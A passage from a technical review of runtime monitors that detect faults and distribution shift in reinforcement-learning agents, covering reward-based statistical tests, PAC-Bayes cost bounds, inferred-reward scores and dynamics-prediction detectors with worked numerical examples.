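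Greenberg and Mannor designed the partial degradation test for faults that lower the rewards at only some steps. The test computes Σ⁻¹(*x* − μ) for each episode, which gives one number per step, and sums each step's numbers over the episodes. It then adds up the lowest 90% of these totals. Adding all of them would give the weighted test, apart from a constant. With HalfCheetah's 40 intervals, the partial test discards the four highest totals, so a few intervals with unusually good results cannot cancel a fall elsewhere. For Gaussian rewards and a small fall, the test is close to optimal if the fault affects the assumed share of steps.

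The mixed test runs the plain mean and the partial test side by side. For each, it computes a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this low under normal operation. The lower of the two p-values becomes the new score, and the monitor calibrates its threshold separately. (The main text of the final paper includes the Hotelling test in the mixture as well, while the appendix lists only the plain mean and the partial test.)

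Combining tests lowers the detection rate only slightly when one of them is much stronger. If each part of the mixed test runs at a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is at most 5%. In the example with a quiet and a noisy step, this stricter threshold lowers the weighted test's detection rate from 94% to 89%. The mixed test detects at least 89% of the faults in that example, and it can also detect faults that show up only in the plain mean.

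### CUSUM and Hotelling

Greenberg and Mannor compared their tests with the plain mean and two established methods. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of how far rewards fall short. In its usual form, the total after step *t* is

$$C_t=\max\!\left(0,\;C_{t-1}+\frac{\mu_t-x_t}{\sigma_t}-k\right),$$

where μ_t and σ_t are the normal mean and standard deviation at that step, and an alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a threshold. Greenberg and Mannor set the allowance *k* to 0.5. Shortfalls smaller than half a standard deviation then tend to disappear, because on average the total shrinks and keeps returning to zero. In the two-step example, the quiet step adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, while the noisy step adds 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The total therefore grows by only about 0.1 per episode, apart from the effect of the resets. CUSUM also assumes independent samples. When rewards are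 positively correlated, ordinary noise accumulates in the total, which forces the threshold up.

The Hotelling test does use the full covariance matrix. It takes the mean reward vector of the last *K* episodes and computes its squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean, multiplied by *K*. The distance grows whether rewards rise or fall, and whichever steps are affected. This generality reduces the test's power to detect a fall. In the two-step example, it detects the fault 82% of the time, compared with 94% for the weighted test. With 40 intervals per episode and a fall that the weighted test still detected 94% of the time, the Hotelling test would detect the fall only about 28% of the time, because noise in all 40 directions enters the distance, just as irrelevant features dilute the Mahalanobis score for images.

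### Resampling whole episodes

In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor ran tests after each of the 40 intervals in an episode, using both a short and a long window of recent episodes. That makes 4,000 tests over 50 episodes. Dividing an overall 5% false-alarm rate equally among them would be much too strict, because consecutive tests share most of their data and their false alarms cluster.

Greenberg and Mannor find a less strict threshold by simulation:

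1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, with replacement, and join them into an artificial run of 50 episodes, preceded by enough episodes to fill the longer window.
2. Apply every test at every point where the real monitor would apply it, and record the lowest p-value in the run.
3. Repeat this many times, and set the alarm threshold so that the lowest p-value falls below it in 5% of the artificial runs.

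The artificial runs keep each episode whole, so they preserve the correlations and unequal variances within it. The procedure works for any test, including several tests run together, and does not assume a Gaussian distribution.

The p-values also come from resampling, and with *B* resamples the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1). If more than 5% of the artificial runs reach this minimum, the threshold equals the minimum and no result can fall below it, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor's program checks for this case and recommends increasing *B* or accepting more false alarms.

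Another problem is that the same reference episodes determine both the weights and the threshold, which makes false alarms more frequent on new episodes. For Gaussian rewards with 40 intervals and 100 reference episodes, a test on one new episode would have a false-alarm rate of about 16% instead of 5%. The rate would be about 8% with 300 reference episodes and 5.1% with 10,000. Operators with few recordings could reserve some episodes for setting the threshold, as in conformal calibration.

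In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor varied the number of reference episodes from 100 to 10,000. With 100 episodes, the largest weights fell on the right intervals, but some later weights were noisy. They judged 300 episodes enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably, and results with 3,000 were almost indistinguishable from those with 10,000. The chance of detecting a 30% higher control cost or 10% lower gravity was similar for every sample size. Averaging over intervals makes such small samples possible, because a covariance matrix for all 1,000 steps, estimated from 300 episodes, would have no inverse.

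### Results on the three tasks

Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent on each task with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, froze it, and recorded its rewards under normal conditions.

| Task | Reference episodes | Steps per episode | Intervals used for the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3,000 | 200 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Humanoid | 5,000 | 200 | 10 |

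They then changed the simulator. In all three tasks, they raised the control cost, which is the reward's penalty for using force. They also changed the pendulum's length and mass, added noise to its actions, changed the cheetah's mass and gravity, and altered the humanoid's leg size. For each change, they ran 100 blocks of 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task, with normal episodes before each block. They set the thresholds so that 5% of normal blocks would contain a false alarm.

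On fresh normal episodes, all of the tests had false-alarm rates close to 5%, though with 100 blocks each measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The fresh episodes came from the same simulator as the reference data, so this confirms that the resampling works when episodes are independent and comparable, but provides no evidence about deployments where they are not.

The covariance-based tests detected higher control costs in every block on all three tasks, as well as noisy actions in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean and CUSUM detected few of these changes. In Pendulum, the plain mean did not detect higher control costs even when they tripled.

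Tripling the control cost can be hard to detect because it is usually a small part of Pendulum's reward, which also depends on the pole's angle and speed. The variance of the reward differs by up to five orders of magnitude between steps, so the noisiest steps hide small changes in the average. In a two-step episode with variances of 1 and 100,000, the plain mean would need about 25,000 times as many episodes as the weighted test to detect the same change.

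A change in control cost is also an unusual kind of fault. The frozen policy does not respond to it, so the agent uses the same force and visits the same states as before. Only the reward changes, as if electricity had become more expensive. A Gaussian score on states would correctly stay flat, because the robot's behaviour has not changed. These results are strong evidence that the test can find small changes in reward, but weaker evidence that it detects failing robots. Results were less uniform for changes in mass, gravity and body size, which are closer to real faults.

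In HalfCheetah, the short look-back window quickly detected a 30% increase in control cost, but only the long one detected a 10% increase. The number of episodes needed to detect a fall in reward is inversely proportional to the square of the fall's size, so a fall one-third as large requires about nine times as many episodes. Running both windows lets the monitor detect large falls quickly and still detect small ones.

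These experiments do not show how reward tests compare with scores on states, and neither does the six-task comparison by Mittag and colleagues.

### When more data makes a test worse

In HalfCheetah, the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with the whole episode. In some scenarios, the plain mean and CUSUM did worse with ten full episodes than with only the first 100 steps. Greenberg writes in a summary of the work that detection power is lost during the first episode and not fully recovered even after many more.

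The two-step example shows why, if the quiet step comes first. After the quiet step of a single episode, the reward has fallen by one standard deviation, and the plain mean detects the fault 26% of the time. After the noisy step, the total has fallen by 0.2 standard deviations, and the detection rate drops to 7%. The plain mean would need 26 complete episodes to return to a 26% detection rate. The weighted test's detection rate barely changes, going from 25.9% to 26.1%, because the test gives the noisy reward very little weight.

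In HalfCheetah, rewards are noisier late in the episode, so the weighted test relies mostly on early steps. This helps it detect faults that are present from the start. But if a motor works normally at first and then overheats, most of the lost reward would come at steps the test gives little weight.

### A longer pendulum

The weighted test showed a more serious weakness when the pendulum was lengthened. Some rewards fell, but the rewards at heavily weighted steps rose slightly, so the test mostly measured the improvement and failed. The partial test was more robust than the weighted test when Greenberg and Mannor increased gravity in HalfCheetah, but in Pendulum it could not overcome the extreme differences between the steps' weights.

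The two-step example can reproduce this failure. Suppose a fault raises the quiet reward by 0.1 and lowers the noisy reward by 5. The return falls by 4.9 per episode, and over ten episodes the plain mean detects this 46% of the time. The weighted score rises by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, and its alarm rate drops to 3.6%, below the false-alarm rate. The partial test gives the same result because 90% of two steps rounds up to both.

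Greenberg and Mannor address this problem with the mixed test. With each part at a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the plain mean still detects the fault in the example 34% of the time, so the mixed test detects it at least that often. In the experiments, only the mixed test performed well in every scenario, and it was never far behind the better of its two parts. It is therefore the safest default of the tests they compared, at least when operators do not know in advance which steps a fault will affect. It still misses faults that neither part detects, such as a small fall on noisy steps that the plain mean would need hundreds of episodes to find.

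A shorter pole had the opposite effect. Rewards at heavily weighted steps fell while the episode's average reward rose, and the covariance-based tests raised alarms. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as an advantage, because a slight change may give early warning of a larger one. But an operator who took the alarm to mean that overall performance had dropped would be wrong in this case, so it makes sense to check the unweighted return before stopping the agent.

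The test also assumes that the covariance stays the same. If a fault makes an agent erratic, with some episodes much better and others much worse, the mean may not change. Doubling the variance of the score would raise the chance of an alarm on a single Gaussian test only from 5% to 12%.

### Rewards measured in deployment

The method needs a reward for every step while the agent is working. In a simulation, the program that computes the physics also computes the reward. For a real running robot, an operator would have to measure its speed and the force it uses as accurately as in the reference data. This kind of difficulty led Müller and colleagues to leave rewards out. Even where rewards are available, they may measure the wrong thing, which no test on rewards can correct.

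Measurement noise would remove much of the advantage that the covariance-based tests had in Pendulum. Suppose the reward has a variance of 0.0001 at one step and 10 at another. The weighted test then needs about 25,000 times fewer episodes than the plain mean. If measuring the reward adds independent noise with a variance of 0.01 at both steps, the variances become 0.0101 and 10.01, and the factor falls to about 250. The weighted test is still much better, but results from a simulator that measures rewards exactly overstate its advantage on a physical robot.

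If a task gives a reward only at the end, the vector has only one informative entry. Greenberg and Mannor point out that the test then becomes similar to a standard test that treats each episode as one sample.

### Comparable episodes and a fixed policy

The covariance matrix assigns a variance to each step, so the agent should be doing roughly the same thing at step 100 of every episode. This is true of a cheetah that always starts from a standing position, but not of a delivery vehicle whose routes differ, which may be parking at step 100 in one episode and driving on a motorway in another. If every step has the same mix of parts of the task across episodes, the steps have similar variances and the weighted test has little advantage over the plain mean. Grouping steps by the stage of the job instead of by time might restore some of that advantage.

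The threshold also assumes that episodes are independent. Suppose half the variance of the score comes from the weather, which stays the same for ten episodes at a time. Resampling single episodes mixes good and bad weather, so it underestimates how often ten bad episodes come in a row. A single test on ten episodes with the same weather would have a false-alarm rate of 24% instead of 5%. Resampling whole spells of weather would avoid this, but the operator would need recordings from many separate spells.

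A system that never restarts can still meet the requirements. Greenberg and Mannor suggest using recordings of other copies of the same system as the reference episodes, if there are enough recordings to estimate the covariance. A company with several hundred similar machines could compare one machine's first month with the first months of the others.

Finally, the policy must stay fixed. Greenberg describes the intended use as training the agent, freezing it, testing it and then putting it into operation, with recordings from the test period as the reference data. He gives autonomous driving and automatic insulin injection as examples where operators cannot let an agent keep learning. If developers update the policy, the old mean, weights and threshold no longer apply. If the new policy gets higher rewards, they could later fall back to the old reference level without triggering an alarm.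 After each update, the developers would have to record new reference episodes, about 300 in a task like HalfCheetah.

Even when all these conditions hold, an alarm means only that rewards have probably fallen. With a long enough window, the test will detect falls too small to matter. Greenberg and Mannor suggest that future work could test whether rewards have fallen by more than a small permitted amount, rather than whether they have fallen at all. For the weighted test, an operator could do this by subtracting that amount from every reference reward before setting the threshold.

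## Comparing reward with a guarantee, a prediction or an inferred goal

Greenberg and Mannor's tests compare an agent's rewards with those recorded from the same agent in normal operation. A monitor can also take the expected reward from a guarantee computed during training or from a learned prediction. Without recorded rewards, it can infer a goal from the agent's normal behaviour and check whether new behaviour still serves that goal.

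### A bound on the cost of a policy

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, score each episode by a cost between 0 and 1, where lower is better. For a robot arm that picks up mugs, the cost is 0 if the arm lifts the mug by 10 centimetres without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. The average cost on the training mugs tends to be lower than on new mugs, because training selected a policy that does well on those particular mugs. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics, limits how large this gap can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected cost under training conditions is at most

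$$\overline C=C_S+\sqrt{\frac{D_2+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}},$$

where *C_S* is the average training cost and *m* is the number of training environments, here mugs. The training procedure starts from a random distribution over policies, adjusts it, and draws one policy from the result. *D*₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far the adjusted distribution has moved from the original one. The penalty under the square root therefore grows as training fits the policy more closely to the data and shrinks with more training environments. Most earlier PAC-Bayes bounds cover only the average cost over many randomly drawn policies, but this one holds for the single policy that the robot will use.

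Farid and colleagues report a bound of 0.1 for the arm, with 500 mugs and δ = 0.01. The formula cannot give a value that low, because the penalty alone is at least 0.14 even if *D*₂ is zero. A tighter inequality from a step in their proof could give 0.1 if the policy failed on at most about 3% of the training mugs.

### Testing whether costs contradict the bound

Suppose the robot has completed *n* episodes in deployment with an average cost of *C′*. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent costs can stray from its expected value by chance. If the new conditions are no worse than the training conditions and the bound is correct, the probability of an average cost at least as high as *C′* is no more than

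$$\exp\!\left(-2n\,(C'-\overline C)^2\right)\qquad\text{when } C'>\overline C.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when this value is 0.05 or less. A second version subtracts a margin for chance from *C′* and raises an alarm if the result is still above the bound. It guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per batch of episodes, including the 1% chance that the bound is wrong.

With a bound of 0.1, two failed grasps in a row give exp(−4 × 0.9²) = 0.039, which is enough for an alarm. Two failures and one success give 0.15, and three failures and one success give 0.034. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, both versions detected the change after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm, and neither raised an alarm on mugs. The real-arm result is slightly odd, because an alarm after three attempts requires three failures, and the first two would already have triggered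 it.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the arm fails on 40% of new objects, the monitor typically needs about 17 attempts, and at 20% it needs about 150. The monitor also misses some deterioration, because the guarantee is looser than the policy's actual performance. A policy that fails on 3% of training mugs could fail on 9% of new ones and still be within a bound of 0.1. A test against recorded rewards could eventually detect this change.

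### Why harmless novelty raises no alarm

The monitor uses only costs, so an unfamiliar scene can trigger it only if the robot does worse there. Farid and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that flies between cylindrical obstacles. Its policy receives a depth image and chooses one of several pre-recorded manoeuvres. The cost is 1 when the drone touches an obstacle and falls to 0 at a clearance of 500 millimetres or more.

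The training courses had nine obstacles. In one test, the drone flew courses with four randomly placed obstacles, which lowered its expected cost by only 0.02. Farid and colleagues compared their monitor with two scores that measure how strongly the policy prefers its chosen manoeuvre. One uses the highest softmax probability, and the other, MaxLogit, uses the highest output before the softmax.

| Score | Batches of ten flights flagged on the harmless four-obstacle courses |
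|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 100% |
| MaxLogit | 98.6% |
| Cost compared with the bound | 0.1% |

The two comparison scores also raised too many false alarms on courses like those in training, so their thresholds explain part of the difference. On courses only slightly harder than those in training, the two scores detected the change more often than the cost monitor.

On a real drone, the cost monitor correctly raised no alarm on easier courses. It also raised none on the training courses without wind, although the policy had learned only in simulation. It raised an alarm when a fan produced wind of about 5 metres per second. The depth image does not show wind, so a score computed from the policy's output could not have detected this fault.

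The monitor did not flag the real courses with narrower gaps. Over ten flights, the value in the formula above was 0.19, which means the average cost exceeded the bound by about 0.29. With only ten flights, the excess has to reach 0.39 for the monitor to flag a failure. An excess of 0.29 would have been enough over about 18 flights.

These narrow courses also show that the guarantee does not limit how many faults go undetected. The monitor can raise an alarm, declare conditions normal if costs are clearly below a matching lower bound, or otherwise answer "unknown". Farid and colleagues guarantee a false-negative rate of at most 5%, but they count only harmful conditions that the monitor declares normal. A harmful change that leaves the answer at "unknown", as the narrow gaps did, does not count as an error.

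### Predicting what should already have happened

*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) describes a monitor for devices with too little memory to store a log. The example is a small drone that moves between four stations arranged in a ring, one of which recharges it. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and a counterclockwise move uses 1%. One move in 100 fails and uses no battery. In normal operation, the drone chooses clockwise 10% of the time.

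An ordinary value function predicts the rewards that will follow a state. The reverse return adds up the rewards that came before it:

$$\bar G_t=R_t+\gamma(S_{t-1})\,\bar G_{t-1}.$$

Here the reward *R_t* is the battery used in the latest move. The factor γ is 0 at the charging station and 1 elsewhere, so the total starts again after each charge. The drone stores only this total. During training, the monitor learns the distribution of normal totals for each station and represents it by 20 quantiles. The training data can come from a drone that follows a different policy, if the monitor weights each move by how much more or less likely the normal policy is to choose it than the drone's policy.

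To check the drone, the monitor compares the stored total with the distribution for its current station:

$$P_{\text{anomaly}}=1-\Pr\!\left(\bar G_t-1\le G\le \bar G_t+1\right),$$

where *G* is a normal total at that station. To compute this probability, Zhang and colleagues replace each of the 20 quantiles with a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 and average them.

At the first station counterclockwise from the charger, about 90% of normal visits come straight from the charger, with a total of 1. Most of the others come from drones that went one station further and then turned back, with a total of 4. Perfectly learned quantiles would put 18 values at 1 and two at 4, and a drone that arrives with a total of 1 would then get an anomaly probability of 0.38. If a faulty engine uses an extra 2% of the battery with probability one half at each step, half of first moves give a total of 3 and raise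 the anomaly probability to 0.81, while the other half look normal.

These values are not the chance that the drone is faulty. Even if every normal drone arrived with exactly the same total, a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 would have only 68% of its probability within 1 of its centre, so the reported value can never fall below 0.32. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a proper probability would require an estimate of how common faults are, and leave the choice of alarm threshold to future work.

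In the test, the drone made 10,000 normal moves and then 10,000 with a fault, and the anomaly probability rose once the fault began. It also rose when the navigation system failed and the drone chose the clockwise direction 90% of the time. The score can respond to lower battery use as well as higher, so an alarm does not necessarily mean performance has fallen.

A much simpler monitor, which stores the largest battery use in a single move since the last inspection, would detect the faulty engine with equally little memory. A normal move never uses more than 2% of the battery, while a successful move with the extra drain uses 3% or 4%, so the monitor would reveal the fault after about two moves on average. Zhang and colleagues write that simple heuristics outperform their method on these tasks, which they present as a proof of concept.

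### The simulated arm

In their second task, Reacher, a simulated arm moves its tip to a target. The total restarts when the tip comes within 0.02 of the target, and a neural network replaces the table of quantiles. In one set of faults, the standard deviation of random noise in the arm's actions rises from 0.1 to 0.9, 1.8 or 2.7. In another, each reward falls by 1, 5 or 10 with probability one half. These are large faults, because the arm's trained policy averages a return of only −4 per episode.

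The anomaly probability rose after each fault, but the reported values were above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large variance of the totals and warn that false alarms become more likely. If normal totals follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, an interval of width 2 around even the most typical total contains only about 16% of the probability, so the formula gives an ordinary arm a score of 0.84. A fault can then raise the score only from 0.84 to 1. Measuring how far into the tail a total lies would avoid this, because a typical total would rank near the middle however wide the distribution was.

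### Inferring a reward from normal behaviour

Both methods so far need a recorded cost, reward or resource. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had only the movements of people and taxis. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be a good way to earn reward. They use a version that assigns each trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, the probability

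$$p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r(s,a)\Big),$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training alternates between two steps. The program raises the inferred reward of recorded trajectories relative to those that an artificial agent generates, and then it trains the agent to earn more of the new reward. It repeats this until the results settle.

The reward network has ten output heads, each of which gives its own estimate. For a new state and action, Oh and Iyengar average the ten estimates and standardise the result:

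$$n(s,a)=\frac{\bar r(s,a)-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

using the mean and standard deviation of inferred rewards over all observations. This is a normality score, so low values are suspicious, and they set the threshold at −2. For example, if inferred rewards average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a new observation with an inferred reward of −0.8 scores −2.4 and raises an alarm.

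A second rule, meant to reduce false alarms, allows an alarm only if the ten estimates agree, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5. If five estimates were 1.2 and five were −2.8, their average would still be −0.8, but the monitor would not raise an alarm because their standard deviation would be 2.

Oh and Iyengar tested the score on two sets of location records. GeoLife contains the journeys of individual people, and Oh and Iyengar inferred a separate reward for each of ten of them. The anomalies were mostly journeys by someone else, plus some odd detours that they labelled by hand. The other set contains more than a million taxi trips in Porto, and they inferred one reward for all drivers. The anomalies in this set were trips of more than 50 minutes, which they shortened so that their length would not identify them. Recall is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm, and precision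 is the share of alarms that are correct. The first row shows the best alternative, a recurrent autoencoder, which flags journeys that it reconstructs badly.

| Score | GeoLife recall | GeoLife precision | Taxi recall | Taxi precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 72.0% | 19.9% | 55.5% | 87.1% |
| Inferred reward | 85.0% | 31.4% | 56.6% | 92.4% |
| Inferred reward, heads must agree | 84.0% | 35.3% | 53.4% | 93.6% |

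The inferred reward is clearly better on GeoLife but only slightly better on the taxi trips, where every method missed more than 40% of anomalies. In the GeoLife results, 10% of journeys were anomalous, so the precision figures imply that about 21% of normal journeys raised a false alarm, or 17% when the heads had to agree. Both rates would be too high for most operators.

In one example journey, the score fell during an unusual detour and recovered on the way back, so it can show when an anomaly starts and ends. Averaging the score over the whole journey would hide a short detour. If 10% of steps score −5 and the rest score 0.2, the average is only −0.32.

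### When the inferred goal is wrong

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and Oh and Iyengar call the problem "underspecified". Standardising the score removes only differences of scale and offset. Suppose a driver always takes the same straight road to work and prefers to arrive sooner. Either a reward for arriving or a reward for every metre gained toward the office would explain this behaviour. If the driver turns back halfway, the reward per metre becomes negative immediately, but the reward for arriving stays at zero, its usual value along the road, so a score based on it does not change. The probability formula contains only the total reward for each trajectory, so it does not determine how that reward is divided between steps.

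The formula also shows how close this method is to a Gaussian score. If the total inferred reward of a trajectory were −½*D*², where *D*² is a squared Mahalanobis distance, *p*(τ) would be a Gaussian density. The trajectories with the lowest inferred rewards would then be exactly those with the largest distances. A low score therefore mainly means that a trajectory is unlike the recorded ones. A new route that is just as good could also score low, so this method, unlike the cost monitor, is sensitive to harmless novelty.

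Unfamiliar states cause a further problem because the reward network has to extrapolate. Suppose the recorded driving covers speeds from 20 to 50 kilometres per hour, and the inferred reward rises with speed over that range. At 150 kilometres per hour, all ten heads might extrapolate the trend and agree on a high reward, so a dangerous speed would look especially normal. Oh and Iyengar note that the heads are less diverse than separate networks would be, because they share most of one network. If the heads disagree, the second rule blocks the alarm. Römer and colleagues treated disagreement between copies of a robot policy as a reason to raise an alarm, which makes more sense for detecting unfamiliar states. Oh and Iyengar suggest sending uncertain cases to a person for review.

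### What the monitor must observe and how soon it can respond

| Source of the expected level | What the monitor needs in deployment | Earliest possible alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed bound on cost | The cost of each complete episode | After two episodes |
| Predicted total so far | The state, and the reward or resource use at every step | At the first inspection after the total changes |
| Inferred reward | The state and action at every step | At the first unusual step |

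The cost monitor cannot raise an alarm after a single episode, because even the highest possible cost gives a value of at least exp(−2) = 0.135, which is above 0.05. It is the slowest of the three, but its alarms are the best evidence that the agent is doing worse. It would respond too late for a robot that could injure someone in its first failed episode.

Farid and colleagues suggest replacing incurred costs with predicted ones, so that a robot would not have to fail first. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) comes close to this by predicting a policy's success rate in changed conditions. The prediction for each condition is the share of about 20 real observations that an anomaly detector does not flag. Over twelve conditions, the predictions correlated strongly with measured success. However, the method treats every anomaly as a failure, so harmless novelty would lower the prediction. For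 one of the two policies, the detector with its usual calibration flagged most observations from the changed conditions, so the paper loosened the threshold by assuming a normal success rate of 80% instead of 65%.

A value function can also predict future return. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) trains an agent to run a power network and predicts the distribution of the agent's future return and the uncertainty of that prediction. This could give a warning before any loss occurs, but a prediction made in an unfamiliar state may be as unreliable as an inferred reward. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) uses real outcomes to correct such errors. Its monitor computes a risk score from a frozen robot policy's features during each episode, then updates the last stage of that calculation once the episode's success or failure is known.

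Monitors that run continuously also need a guarantee that holds over repeated tests. Farid and colleagues' 5% limit applies to one batch of episodes, and repeating the test after every episode creates more chances for a false alarm. The method in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) keeps the false-alarm probability below a set level however long the monitor runs. It tests a learned safety condition instead of a cost, but the same statistical approach could apply to costs between 0 and 1.

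Every method that uses outcomes depends on measuring them correctly. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed vision-language model to judge whether a robot had succeeded. As training raised the robot's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, the share of hovers, one kind of failure, that the model accepted as successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. Hovers became rarer, so the accepted ones fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But a judge that missed half of all failures would seriously weaken a cost monitor. If the arm failed on 40% of new objects, the recorded cost would be only 0.2, and the monitor would need about 150 attempts instead of 17 to detect the change.

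## Changed physics and drifting sensors: scores that use time

Operators who cannot record rewards have to detect faults from the states. The Gaussian scores in earlier sections use one state at a time, or the policy's features of that state, so they miss faults that change only how one state follows another. To detect these faults, a monitor has to score several consecutive states together or predict each state from earlier ones.

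### The same distribution at every step

Suppose a sensor's readings contain random noise. In normal operation, each noise value is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. After a fault, each value is 0.9 times the last one plus a fresh random term with variance 0.19:

$$x_t=0.9\,x_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(e_t)=0.19.$$

Each value has variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, so on its own it still follows a standard Gaussian. A one-step Gaussian score therefore has the same distribution before and after the fault, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

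The fault reduces the variance of the difference between neighbouring values from 2 to 0.2. A score that rises as this difference shrinks reaches an AUROC of 0.805 from a single pair. Longer windows improve detection further. Over ten normal readings, the average product of neighbouring values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/3. After the fault, its expected value is 0.9, which is 2.7 of those standard deviations higher.

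Fitting one Gaussian to pairs of neighbouring values is not enough, because the resulting Mahalanobis distance is good at detecting that a correlation has disappeared but poor at detecting that one has appeared. When the reference noise is independent and a fault makes it correlated, the squared distance of a pair is *x*₁² + *x*₂², which averages 2 both before and after the fault. Its AUROC is 0.44, so correlated pairs look slightly more normal than the reference pairs. In the opposite case, where a fault makes correlated noise independent, the average squared distance rises from 2 to 10.5.

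### Disturbances that a controller cancels

A good policy can hide a change in physics by correcting for it. Suppose a cart follows a moving target, so its position normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A learned model predicts its next position from its current position and action, with a standard error of 1 centimetre. A steady wind then pushes the cart 3 centimetres at every step, but the policy compensates, keeping the average position within 10 centimetres of normal. A Gaussian score on position has an AUROC of 0.502, while the prediction error, which shifts by three standard deviations, has an AUROC of 0.97.

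The wind is a semantic anomaly because it changes the world, not just the observations, but a monitor cannot always distinguish semantic from sensory anomalies. If each action moves the cart by *u* and a faulty sensor doubles every position reading, the recorded position changes by 2*u*. Without noise, a working sensor on a cart with motors twice as strong would give the same record. An alarm would be correct in both cases, but the operator would still have to find out whether to repair the sensor or the motors.

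### Uncertainty about the value of an action

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) describes an early monitor based on the agent's own uncertainty. The agent estimates the expected return of each available action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Its network has ten output heads that learn separate estimates. These tend to agree in situations that training covered and differ elsewhere, so the anomaly score is their variance. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds the mean training score by more than one standard deviation. If the scores were Gaussian, that threshold would flag 16% of the training data.

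Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the start and goal of a path-finding task in a small grid, and the landing pad in LunarLander, further and further from their training positions. With ten heads, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose in the grid from 0.674 for the smallest shift to 0.958 for a larger one, and reached 0.903 in LunarLander for the largest shift. But a monitor that flags every state gets an F1 score of 0.667 when normal and anomalous states are equally common, so 0.674 may be hardly better than flagging everything. Another method estimates uncertainty by randomly disabling parts of one network and measuring how much the output varies over 40 or 80 passes. Its F1 score in LunarLander was only 0.280 to 0.484.

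This score also uses only one state at a time. In the cart example, the agent keeps visiting familiar states and choosing familiar actions, so the heads' outputs would probably differ little.

### Predicting several steps ahead

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested monitors that predict future states. They used seven simulated tasks, including LunarLander and four walking or hopping robots, and recorded 10,000 normal episodes for each. They then recorded 1,000 episodes for each of eight faults, which began at a random step:

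- Four sensor faults added independent noise, set readings to zero, multiplied them by a constant, or added an error that grew over time.
- Four physical changes were wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and altered body parts, such as weaker engines.

These sensor faults, unlike most of those in OOD-RL-Bench, changed the readings that the policy acted on. Danesh and Fern avoided faults that made the agent crash immediately, because a crash is trivial to detect. In LunarLander, the average return fell from 213.5 to between 124 and 186 under the sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 under the physical changes.

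Their main detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), keeps a memory of earlier states and produces random samples of future ones. The monitor draws eight samples from each of five networks and averages their absolute differences from the state that actually occurs:

$$A_t=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\lVert s_t-\hat s_t^{(i)}\rVert_1 .$$

Each network predicts further ahead by using its own predictions as inputs. Longer predictions make slow drift easier to detect. Suppose a reading drifts by 0.1 per step and one-step prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. The drift shifts the one-step error by only 0.1 standard deviations. Over 20 steps, the drift adds up to 2. If the random errors accumulate independently, their standard deviation grows to only about 4.5, so the shift is 0.45 standard deviations. In the tests, predictions 10 or 20 steps ahead detected drift much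 better than one-step predictions did, but they typically delayed alarms by about 10 or 20 steps, respectively. They were also worse at detecting sudden faults, such as a reading stuck at zero.

With one-step predictions, RIQN's average AUROC for sensor faults was 0.98 to 1.00 on six of the seven tasks. For physical changes it was 0.78 to 0.87, so the faults that hurt the agent's performance more were usually harder to detect. The sensor figures are doubtful because Danesh and Fern also write that one-step predictions did much worse on drift than on the other three sensor faults, which is impossible on tasks where the average over all four is 1.00.

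The short delays are less impressive given how often the monitor raises false alarms. The monitor feeds its scores into CUSUM, the running total described for rewards, to decide when to raise an alarm. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, it detected sensor faults after 5.1 steps on average but raised false alarms on 17% of normal steps. Alarms raised independently at random on 17% of steps would take 5.9 steps on average. On LunarLander the delay was also 5.1 steps, but with a 7% false-alarm rate, at which random alarms would take about 14 steps. Danesh and Fern consider such rates too high for practical use and call for orders-of-magnitude improvements.

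### Predicting the outcome of each action

RIQN predicts states from earlier states alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM, a detector that also uses the agent's action. PEDM trains five networks to predict the mean and variance of every number in the next state. It draws 200 samples from each network's prediction and scores the step by the smallest mean squared difference between a sample and the actual next state, so one close sample is enough for the step to pass as normal.

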